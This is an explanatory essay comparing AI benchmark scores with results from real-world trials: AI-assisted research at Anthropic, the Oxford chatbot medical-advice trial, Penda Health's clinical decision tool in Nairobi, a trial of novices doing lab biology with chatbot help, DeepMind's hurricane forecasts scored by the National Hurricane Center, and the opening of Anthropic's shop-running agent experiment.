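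An average benchmark score would have hidden that difference, which matters to anyone deciding what to delegate. However, researchers choose which tasks to give an agent and presumably keep back those they expect it to do badly, so the 46 percent success rate is higher than it would be across all research tasks. This selection is the reverse of the one in METR's second trial.

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a METR *Note*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents more than double individual researchers' productivity. The inference depends heavily on those assumptions, because a team can merge more code by writing longer code or doing work that was not worth doing before.

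For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, the kind on which test scores had already differed from maintainers' verdicts.

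METR is a more independent observer than OpenAI's own staff, but outsiders cannot check how it reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Harrison similarly had to wait three years to see the calculations on his watch.

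## People using chatbots for medical advice and laboratory work

A maintainer can judge a code change after the AI system has finished writing it, but a person seeking medical advice from a chatbot has to supply the facts in conversation and then make sense of the answer. Exam questions leave out both tasks. An exam benchmark may still rank models in the right order, but it measures only the model, while patients will rely on a person and a model together.

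Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose measuring the difference a system makes to its user:

utility = what a person can do with the system − what the person can do without it

The 28 cases examined range from classrooms to law offices, and in each one good test scores had not led to good results in use. The cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how common the problem is. But the formula is good because filling it in requires finding out how people manage on their own, usually by having a control group do the same task without the system.

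### Ten illnesses and 1,298 volunteers

Researchers led from Oxford tested chatbots as medical advisers to the public in a preregistered trial of this kind, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,298 online participants chosen to reflect the UK's adult population. Each received a medical scenario written by doctors and had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

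There were ten scenarios. In one, which VentureBeat recounts, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a crippling headache on a night out. The description includes an important clue (it hurts to look down) and distractions such as his drinking and recent exams. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and needs to go to hospital at once. A team of physicians had agreed unanimously on the right answers, which served as the reference values.

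The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group used a chatbot running GPT-4o, another used Llama 3 and a third used Command R+. The fourth, the control group, could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of them typed the symptoms into a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The figures in the table come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

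| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a chatbot | 34.5% at most | about 43% |
| People without a chatbot | 47.0% | about 43% |

By Mondal and Bhardwaj's formula, the chatbots' utility for naming a relevant condition was minus 12.5 percentage points in even the best of the three chatbot groups, where 34.5 percent of people named one, compared with 47.0 percent in the control group. The utility for deciding what to do was about zero. VentureBeat reports that the control group was 76 percent more likely to name a relevant condition, but 47.0 is 36 percent more than 34.5. The larger figure is probably a ratio of odds, which is much higher than a ratio of percentages when the outcome is common.

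The researchers needed the control group to learn that people with chatbots did worse than people with a search engine. Without it, they would have known only that people with chatbots did worse than chatbots alone.

The team also compared these results with the models' scores on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models' exam scores were higher than the success rates of people using them. In some cases, the exam score was above 80 percent while the users' success rate was below 20 percent.

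Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that the models' high scores "alone" are somewhat misleading, since experts probably wrote the questions. The 94.9 percent may partly measure what a skilled person can get out of a model, and a doctor using the same chatbot might come close to that score. But health services are considering such chatbots for members of the public, who do not have that skill.

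### Half the answer lost on the way in, half on the way out

When tested alone, the models identified at least one relevant condition in an average of 94.9 percent of cases. In the chat logs, one came up in 65.7 percent of the conversations with GPT-4o, and no more than 34.5 percent of its users gave one as their final answer. The success rate therefore fell by about 29 points before the chatbot made its suggestions and by about 31 more afterwards.

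The first loss came mostly from what people typed. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that came on after a takeaway and made them vomit, but did not say where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. The model was partly at fault, because a doctor would have asked where it hurt.

Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two participants described the bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, both mentioning a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to seek immediate help. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o said it might be a migraine and told them to rest in a dark room, advice that could kill someone with this condition. An exam question has one fixed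 wording, so the score would have reflected at most one of these answers.

The second loss is harder to blame on anyone. Bean and colleagues found that the chatbots often mixed good and bad suggestions, and that users struggled to tell them apart. A benchmark that gives credit when any relevant condition appears in the answer does not measure this.

The participants were not ill, which may have made the trial too hard or too easy on the chatbots. A person with real gallstones knows where the pain is and can answer follow-up questions that the written scenario doesn't cover. But Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist, told VentureBeat that somebody in blinding pain would not write a careful message. The control group worked from the same scenarios, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than any of the percentages alone.

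### Simulated patients gave the wrong sign

Recruiting 1,298 people is expensive, and many developers would prefer to have one model play the patient while another gives advice. The Oxford team also tried this, telling a language model to act as a patient, describe the scenario in everyday words, keep its messages short, and not use medical knowledge or make up symptoms. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time.

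A developer who compared that result with the control group's 47 percent would have concluded that chatbots help people by about 14 points. Real people who used the chatbots did at least 12 points worse than the control group.

The simulation probably failed because people were bad at passing on the clues and at picking out the right condition from the chatbot's reply, and a language model is good at both. The model had the whole scenario in front of it, so it could present the clues in an orderly way, and it could read a long reply closely. It was also likely to recognise the right answer when the chatbot offered one, because telling a model not to use medical knowledge doesn't remove what it learned in training.

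More careful simulations are still useful for finding faults before release. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated patients for testing medical triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. The developers based the patients on real conversations, and local teams checked them. Real users' conversations were still longer and more varied than the simulated ones. *SIM-UT* recommends continued monitoring after release because simulation catches only some failures.

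### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi

Results from clinics are more encouraging. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the clinical officer's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart, and she heard the sign of a defect that a specialist later confirmed.

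Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits over 11 weeks. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Physicians then graded a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the physicians and provided several of its authors.

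Patients' reports of their recovery differed less. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. Chance could easily explain that gap.

The tool also worked badly at first, for reasons that no benchmark would have revealed. Clinicians had to press a button to use an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits. When Penda put the new version into its clinics, simultaneous requests slowed the system so much that warnings arrived too late. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red warnings left nearly as many problems uncorrected as those who couldn't. Clinicians acted on the warnings much more often only after Penda sped up the software, coached its staff and showed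 each clinician how they compared with colleagues.

### The randomised follow-up

Penda's clinics then took part in a stricter trial with a different funder, the Gates Foundation. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Their main outcome, fixed in advance, was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered some harm, such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

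Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Michigan Public reports this as a "23% decrease in treatment failures", although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

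The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If patients at the first clinic were sicker, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse. Comparing patients within each clinic is therefore sensible, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment deserves some suspicion, and this one could also be due to chance.

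The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2 percent to 1 percent. Such a fall would lower the odds of failure by about 50 percent, which is just outside the plausible range, so AI Consult almost certainly did not halve the failure rate, though a smaller benefit is possible. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, which is 14 times as many as took part.

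The family physicians also graded 2,000 sets of notes and found better diagnoses and treatment plans with AI Consult. This supports OpenAI's earlier finding, and OpenAI did not choose this panel. But the software let clinicians copy suggestions into the patient's record, so the physicians may have been grading some of GPT-4o's writing along with the clinicians' decisions. Prescribing was not clearly better, as the trial found no difference in how often feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment or in how clinicians handled high blood pressure.

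As in the Oxford trial, some of the model's good advice went unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these cases and ignored it in 23.2 percent. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in 28.4 percent. Penda had coached its staff to heed the warnings in the 2025 study. The trial added no incentives, which is closer to how most clinics would use such a tool.

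AI Consult probably did better than the Oxford chatbots mainly because its users were trained. A clinical officer knows which symptoms to write down and can often recognise a bad suggestion. The tool also reads the notes automatically, so the officer doesn't have to ask it a question. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two trials measured different things.

### Chatbots that ask the questions

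Chatbots can also interview patients, which is another way to deal with those who leave things out. In a study published in The Lancet, 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before seeing their doctor. Physicians watched every conversation and could stop it for safety reasons set in advance. They never had to, but they corrected or added to as many as six conversations, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half the cases.

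These were patients with real complaints, unlike the volunteers in the Oxford trial. None of the 98 conversations was stopped, but the true rate could still be about 3 in 100, which would mean many dangerous conversations in a busy health service. Google's parent company paid for the study. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off than with an ordinary questionnaire.

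Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina did about as well as specialists on stored photographs, but at first it worked less well in clinics. In 2020 a team led by Emma Beede reported that when nurses at 11 Thai clinics used the system, it rejected roughly a fifth of their pictures as too poor to grade, often because the rooms were not dark enough. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting. But in a later, larger study at nine Thai sites, which Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2022, the system detected about 91 percent of the cases that threatened the patient's sight, compared with about 85 percent for specialists. Like H1's voyage to Lisbon, the early trial was worth running because it found faults while there was still time to fix them.

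### Novices at the laboratory bench

Developers hope that chatbots will make untrained people more capable in medicine, but governments and AI companies fear the same effect in some parts of biology, where it could let a novice produce a dangerous virus. Written tests gave them reason to worry. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

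Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use chatbots and the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together represent the stages of making a virus. The companies' safety filters were switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

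The outcome registered in advance was completing the three core tasks.

| Group | Completed all three core tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and internet | 4 of 77 | 5.2% |
| Internet only | 5 of 76 | 6.6% |

The risk ratio was 0.79, meaning that people with chatbots succeeded about four-fifths as often as those without. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so on this evidence alone, chatbots might have cut a novice's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubled them. Two more successes would have put the chatbot group ahead.

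The trial was imprecise because the work was much harder than its designers expected. They had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the chatbot group would finish. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the chatbots helped a little. Their users did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant, and they got further through most of the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how uncertain the main result was, which makes it weaker evidence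 than the registered outcome would have been with more successes.

The team also lowered the pass mark for one of the core tasks after the laboratory work ended. This is usually a serious fault, but the researchers did not yet know which participants had used chatbots, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group. James Short had no such safeguard when he published H4's rate after the Jamaica voyage.

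### Written answers and practical skill

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also gave chatbots to novices, but the tasks were written questions and work on a computer. Novices with chatbots beat those who had only the internet, and sometimes beat experts. The sample was small, with ten people answering the written and multiple-choice questions over two months and 47 doing the computing tasks.

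Their result makes it less likely that failed conversations, like those in the Oxford trial, alone explain the laboratory result. Novices can get good written answers from a chatbot if they have enough time, but laboratory work also takes practical skills that are hard to convey in writing. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, presumably because a video can show how an experienced person handles the equipment.

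Communication between people and chatbots was still part of the problem. Hong and colleagues found that 40 percent of the chatbot group never sent a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined one. The models often gave wrong details on one of the tasks, which a novice would have trouble noticing. People who used the chatbots more did no better at the one task where the researchers could check this, and the group's confidence in the chatbots fell between weeks two and eight. In the internet-only group, a growing number of people believed that a chatbot would have helped.

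A result this uncertain has different consequences in medicine and in biosecurity. A clinic should not pay for a tool if the interval for its effect includes no benefit, but a government can't treat the same interval as proof that a model is safe, because the upper end may still be too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives a rough idea of what would be too high. Its forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold increase in novices' success, an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely. The trial makes a fivefold increase unlikely for the models of mid-2025. Although the trial had a registered outcome, nobody had agreed beforehand on what size of effect would be acceptable.

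### Were the models out of date?

By the time people could read these trials, the companies had newer models on sale.

| Trial | Models | When people used them | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, medical advice | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Models current in late 2024 | February 2026 |
| Penda, randomised trial | GPT-4o | April to July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Laboratory novices | Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | June to August 2025 | February 2026 |

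The Penda trial was published on 26 June, more than eleven months after the last patient joined, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The models changed even during the eight-week laboratory trial, because OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1.

Adam Mahdi, the senior author of the Oxford trial, told Science News that the models' medical knowledge was already so good that it would have been hard to improve. "The problem was interaction with people," he said. This is convincing for naming the illness, where the models alone scored 94.9 percent, but less so for choosing what to do, where they scored only 56.3 percent. Newer models may also interact better, for instance by asking where the pain is before suggesting anything.

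*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested newer models without users. It gave 112 written cases to 15 chatbots, 14 of them released between March 2025 and March 2026. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of emergencies about 5.5 percent of the time, or 6.7 percent in a second analysis. But each chatbot received a complete description in a single message, so the study didn't test whether it could get the same facts from a distressed person. No randomised trial of the public using 2026 models for medical advice seems to have appeared yet, and the Oxford percentages don't describe those models.

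The objection is weaker in clinics, which do not always want the newest model. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because a warning is useless if it arrives after the patient has left the room. Clinics would need the coaching and faster software with any model.

The age of the chatbot tested matters most when a trial has found little danger. If an old chatbot failed to help patients, anyone who wants to sell a new one can run another trial, and patients lose little by waiting in the meantime. But if an old chatbot barely helped novices in a laboratory, a government that relies on that result may be wrong about the next model without anyone noticing. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks comes slowly, and policymakers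 can do harm either by acting too soon or by waiting for proof.

When the Harrisons altered H4 after the voyage to Jamaica, the Board of Longitude could test the altered watch on a voyage to Barbados, and the result held until someone altered the watch again. But an AI company may replace a model several times in as much time as passed between those voyages. *SIM-UT* advises rechecking safety fixes after every update. A research team can make this easier by keeping its scenarios, scoring and recruitment method ready to reuse, as the Oxford team could do with its ten illnesses.

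Penda partly solves this problem with what it calls shadow mode, in which AI Consult checks the notes from real visits but hides its warnings from the clinician. In the 2025 study, Penda used shadow mode to see which warnings the control group would have received. A clinic could use the same method to compare a new model with the old one on a week's patients, at no risk to them. It would still have to show the warnings to some clinicians to find out whether they act on them.

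## AI hurricane forecasts scored by the US National Hurricane Center

A hurricane forecast is easier to score than medical advice, because the storm's real path becomes known within days and the result doesn't depend on how a patient or clinician acts on the model's output. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center scored an AI model from Google DeepMind alongside its own forecasters and the older computer models. The test was similar to the Barbados trial. Both took place in live conditions with an outside body keeping the record, and both measured errors in nautical miles against a separately established reference value.

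### Scores on past storms

Conventional weather models solve the physical equations that govern how air moves, while an AI weather model learns from past weather records how the atmosphere tends to change. DeepMind's model divides the globe into squares about 28 kilometres wide, predicts conditions six hours ahead, and then uses that prediction to forecast the next six hours. A five-day forecast takes 20 steps. In 2025 the system made 50 slightly different forecasts each time it ran. DeepMind calls the model WeatherNext Cyclones. The Center's records use the name GDMI, which *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a page on the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, identifies as the Center's processed version of the model.

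Google DeepMind trained its model on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and on expert records of almost 5,000 storms, then scored it on storms from 2023 and 2024. DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts were as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Other researchers have built *TCBench* (2026), a public benchmark for comparing AI models on past storms, which includes DeepMind's model among its baselines.

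A model's scores on past storms can be too high even if the developer keeps those storms out of the training data. The developer knows how the storms turned out, and can build several versions of the model and keep the one that does best on them. Archives of past weather include observations that arrived too late for a forecaster to use at the time. Running slowly or sometimes failing to run also doesn't lower a model's score in these tests.

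DeepMind announced in June 2025 that the Center's forecasters would evaluate the model in real time that season, according to Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025). *Nature* did not publish the results on past storms until August 2026. The Center had the live forecasts on file long before then, so DeepMind could not have improved them afterwards.

### How the Center measures an error

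Every six hours during a storm, the Center forecasts the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the storm, its specialists draw up a "best track", their final estimate of the storm's path and wind speeds. The track error is the great-circle distance (the shortest distance over the Earth's surface) between the forecast position and the best-track position at that time.

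Suppose a three-day forecast puts the centre at 25 degrees north and 75 degrees west, but the best track puts it at 25.5 north and 74 west. A nautical mile is one sixtieth of a degree of latitude, practically the same as the geographical mile in the 1714 Act. Over so short a distance, Pythagoras's theorem is accurate enough:

north-south error = 0.5 × 60 = 30 nautical miles

east-west error = 1 × 60 × cos 25.25° = 54 nautical miles

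track error = √(30² + 54²) = 62 nautical miles

That is about 71 ordinary miles, and close to the average three-day error of DeepMind's model in the Atlantic in 2025.

The Center also accounts for the time models take to run. The main US weather model, the GFS, finishes its noon run at about four in the afternoon, an hour after the Center has to publish its noon forecast. Forecasters therefore take the morning run and shift it to match the storm's observed position at noon. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares only versions that were ready in time. It scores all of them on the same set of forecasts, so a model gains no advantage over the others in the table by skipping difficult storms.

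An average error also depends on how hard the season was. The Center runs a simple baseline called CLIPER5, which knows the storm's current motion and how past storms behaved but nothing about the present state of the atmosphere. A forecast's skill is its improvement on that baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

For wind speed, the Center uses a similar baseline that also accounts for storms weakening over land. In the Atlantic in 2025, the skill of the official five-day wind forecasts rose to 46 percent, from 32 percent over the previous five years, even though their average error grew from 13.6 to 20.4 knots. Skill rose because the baseline's error almost doubled, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots.

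### The Atlantic in 2025

The table gives average track errors in nautical miles. The European model is the main physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

| Lead time | Forecasts scored | DeepMind | Official forecast | European model | GFS | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 193 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 22.4 | 26.8 | 41.0 |
| 1 day | 170 | 26.4 | 31.1 | 37.8 | 46.0 | 88.8 |
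| 2 days | 135 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 65.2 | 78.9 | 191.0 |
| 3 days | 103 | 66.5 | 81.4 | 102.7 | 128.6 | 293.5 |
| 4 days | 78 | 111.7 | 113.9 | 126.2 | 221.3 | 377.2 |
| 5 days | 59 | 173.1 | 168.5 | 174.5 | 362.3 | 428.8 |

DeepMind's three-day error of 66.5 miles was almost the same as the European model's two-day error of 65.2. DeepMind's test on past storms had also shown an advantage of about a day, but that test used the European Centre's ensemble, a large set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions, so the two results are not exactly comparable. By five days, the advantage over the European model had shrunk to less than an hour. In the eastern Pacific it was still more than a day, since DeepMind's five-day error of 87.3 miles was lower than the European model's four-day error of 99.8.

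The live season's track forecasts broadly confirmed the earlier score, though they did better than expected in one ocean and worse in the other at the longest range. Both the ranking and the size of the improvement held up, probably because forecasting a new storm is almost the same task as forecasting an old one. In the ImageNet retest, only the ranking held up.

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. At three days, the model's skill was 77 percent and the official forecast's was 72 percent, a seemingly small difference that corresponds to an 18 percent smaller error in miles. The forecasters could consult the model, so its lead over the official forecast is harder to interpret than its lead over the physics-based models.

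The comparison leaves out some difficult forecasts. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms, and the Center also dropped any case where another model in the table had no forecast. The Center's average two-day error was 53.4 miles over all 148 of its forecasts but 49.2 miles over the 135 in the table, which implies an average error of about 97 miles on the 13 left out. Still, DeepMind's model would have needed an average error of about 178 miles on those 13 to lose its lead over the official forecast at two days.

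### Wind speed was harder

The results for maximum wind speed, given as average errors in knots, are less impressive. HAFS-A is a US physics-based hurricane model that covers a limited region in finer detail.

| Lead time | Forecasts scored | DeepMind | Official forecast | HAFS-A | European model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 195 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| 1 day | 174 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 10.7 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
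| 2 days | 137 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 15.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 |
| 3 days | 104 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| 4 days | 78 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 20.6 | 32.2 | 35.0 |
| 5 days | 59 | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 35.3 | 37.3 |

DeepMind's model was about as accurate as the official forecast from one to four days ahead, and more accurate than HAFS-A. It did worse in the eastern Pacific, where the official forecast had a smaller wind error at every lead time. At five days, HAFS-A's average error there was 12.0 knots, compared with 16.7 for DeepMind's model.

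DeepMind's chart of recent seasons shows a three-day wind error of around 11 knots for its model. In live forecasts, the error was 14.6 knots in the Atlantic and 12.9 in the eastern Pacific. Atlantic storms were exceptionally hard to predict in 2025, with 23 episodes of rapid intensification, in which the wind rises by at least 30 knots in a day. But most eastern Pacific forecasts were easier than usual, so the model probably fell somewhat short of its earlier wind score. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the chart and the live figures cover different storms.

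Other AI models were much worse at forecasting wind speed. The European Centre's AI model predicted tracks better than its conventional one in 2025 but showed "no skill whatsoever" on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The conventional model was hardly better on intensity, and the table shows that it did worse than the baseline at one and two days. Both are global models with coarse grids, which blur the narrow ring of strongest winds around a hurricane's eye. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent tendency for AI models to underestimate storm strength. DeepMind's model has a coarse grid too, but DeepMind also trained it directly on recorded wind speeds.

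The wind forecasts from DeepMind's model can still be improved. In *TC-Next*, Wang, Chen and Luo (2026) fed the model's general weather forecasts for the 2025 western Pacific season into a separate program that also uses satellite images. The program's average wind errors were lower than those of DeepMind's own storm tracker at every lead time tested, from 6 to 24 hours. However, that test used past storms, with the benefit of hindsight, and TC-Next has not yet been tested in a live season, as DeepMind's model has.

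### The people who keep the score

The Center is not fully independent of DeepMind. Google engineers developed the model closely with scientists from the Center and from a Colorado State University institute, according to Michigan Public (2025). John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who are listed first on the verification report, also co-wrote DeepMind's *Nature* paper. Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science operations officer, is another co-author of that paper. He told the National Weather Service that staff tested the AI tools thoroughly before relying on them for operational decisions.

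These people have reasons to want the model to succeed, but they also work for an agency whose forecasters it was beating. The Center's specialists also draw up the best track, the reference against which their own forecasts are scored. The scoring leaves little to their judgement, because calculating a distance is simple arithmetic and the Center published the rules along with the results. Otherwise, this conflict would be worse than Maskelyne's at Barbados. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page also has a file of its individual forecast errors going back to 1970, which anyone can check.

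The best track involves some judgement, because the specialists smooth small wobbles in a storm's path. Cangialosi and colleagues say the track may differ by 5 to 10 miles or more from a storm's precise location at a given moment. That difference matters for 12-hour forecasts, where the models' errors are around 20 miles, but much less for three-day forecasts. The UK Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* scores forecasts against positions reported in real time, and notes that using best tracks instead usually changes a season's averages only slightly.

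### A second season

The model kept its lead in 2026. Up to 6 September, its track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were lower than those of the official forecast and every other publicly available model, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center and another co-author of the *Nature* paper. The Center published its report on 2025 in March 2026, so its full verification of 2026 is probably some months away.

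Franklin compiled those figures before the Atlantic's first hurricane of the season, Isaias, which formed in October and struck near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, as a Category 2 storm. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models at first forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Panhandle from the start. Like William Harrison's prediction at Madeira, DeepMind's forecast contradicted the usual method. Journalists notice successes like this one, so a full season's average is better evidence.

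Hurricane Melissa in 2025 shows how far one forecast's error can be from the average. The official forecast issued four days before the storm hit Jamaica had a track error of 11 nautical miles, according to NOAA, the Center's parent agency. The Center's average four-day error that season was 110.5 nautical miles.

### Few storms and no pass mark

A season provides less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. A storm that lasts ten days produces about 20 five-day forecasts that the Center can score, so the 59 in the Atlantic tables amount to about three such storms. Forecasts made six hours apart share most of their errors. If a model gets the winds steering one hurricane wrong, its forecasts may be wrong 20 times for the same reason. The five-day difference of 4.6 miles between DeepMind's model and the official forecast is therefore very weak evidence that one is more accurate than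 the other. The model's lead over the GFS is much more convincing, because it is large, it appears at every lead time in two oceans, and the track results from 2026 are consistent with it.

Nobody set a pass mark for DeepMind's model before the season, but the US government sets annual goals for the official Atlantic forecast. In 2025, the goals were average two-day errors of no more than 52 nautical miles for track and 10 knots for wind. The Center missed both, with errors of 53.4 nautical miles and 13.7 knots. The model averaged 41.4 nautical miles and 12.3 knots over 135 forecasts, which would have met the track goal but not the wind goal. On those same forecasts, the Center would also have met the track goal, with an average error of 49.2 nautical miles. A pass mark therefore also needs a rule about which forecasts count.

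The lack of a pass mark matters less here than it did for the longitude prize. Forecasters already have several models, and they can give more weight to one that has been more accurate without deciding that it is good enough to use alone. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a coastal town have a harder choice, because a model with an average error of 66 miles can still miss by 200 miles on a single forecast.

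Weather suits this kind of scoring unusually well. A forecast cannot alter the storm's path, so the Center can run a dozen models on the same hurricane and compare them all with one outcome, whereas a hospital cannot test a dozen treatments on the same patient in that way. Position and wind speed are also numbers, unlike a maintainer's verdict on a piece of code. But the scores measure only the accuracy of the forecast. To find out whether better forecasts save lives, researchers would have to study who received a warning, who believed it and who could leave, which the best track does not record.

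## A shop, a phone app and a ship's lookout: single trials in real settings

In one season, the National Hurricane Center scored nearly 200 of DeepMind's 12-hour forecasts for the Atlantic. By contrast, testing whether an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through tools such as email and a web browser) can run a shop requires letting it run one, and several months of work produce one result. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues call such trials open-world evaluations in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). The agent gets one long task, or a few, usually in a live setting. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and they judge it mainly by reading the log of its actions.

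### Claude keeps a shop

In the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up the trial with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock and what to charge, and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system. Its instructions were to make a profit and not to run out of money.

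Real customers paid with real money, but parts of the business were simulated. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and the Andon Labs staff who restocked the refrigerator also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The customers were Anthropic employees, who tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

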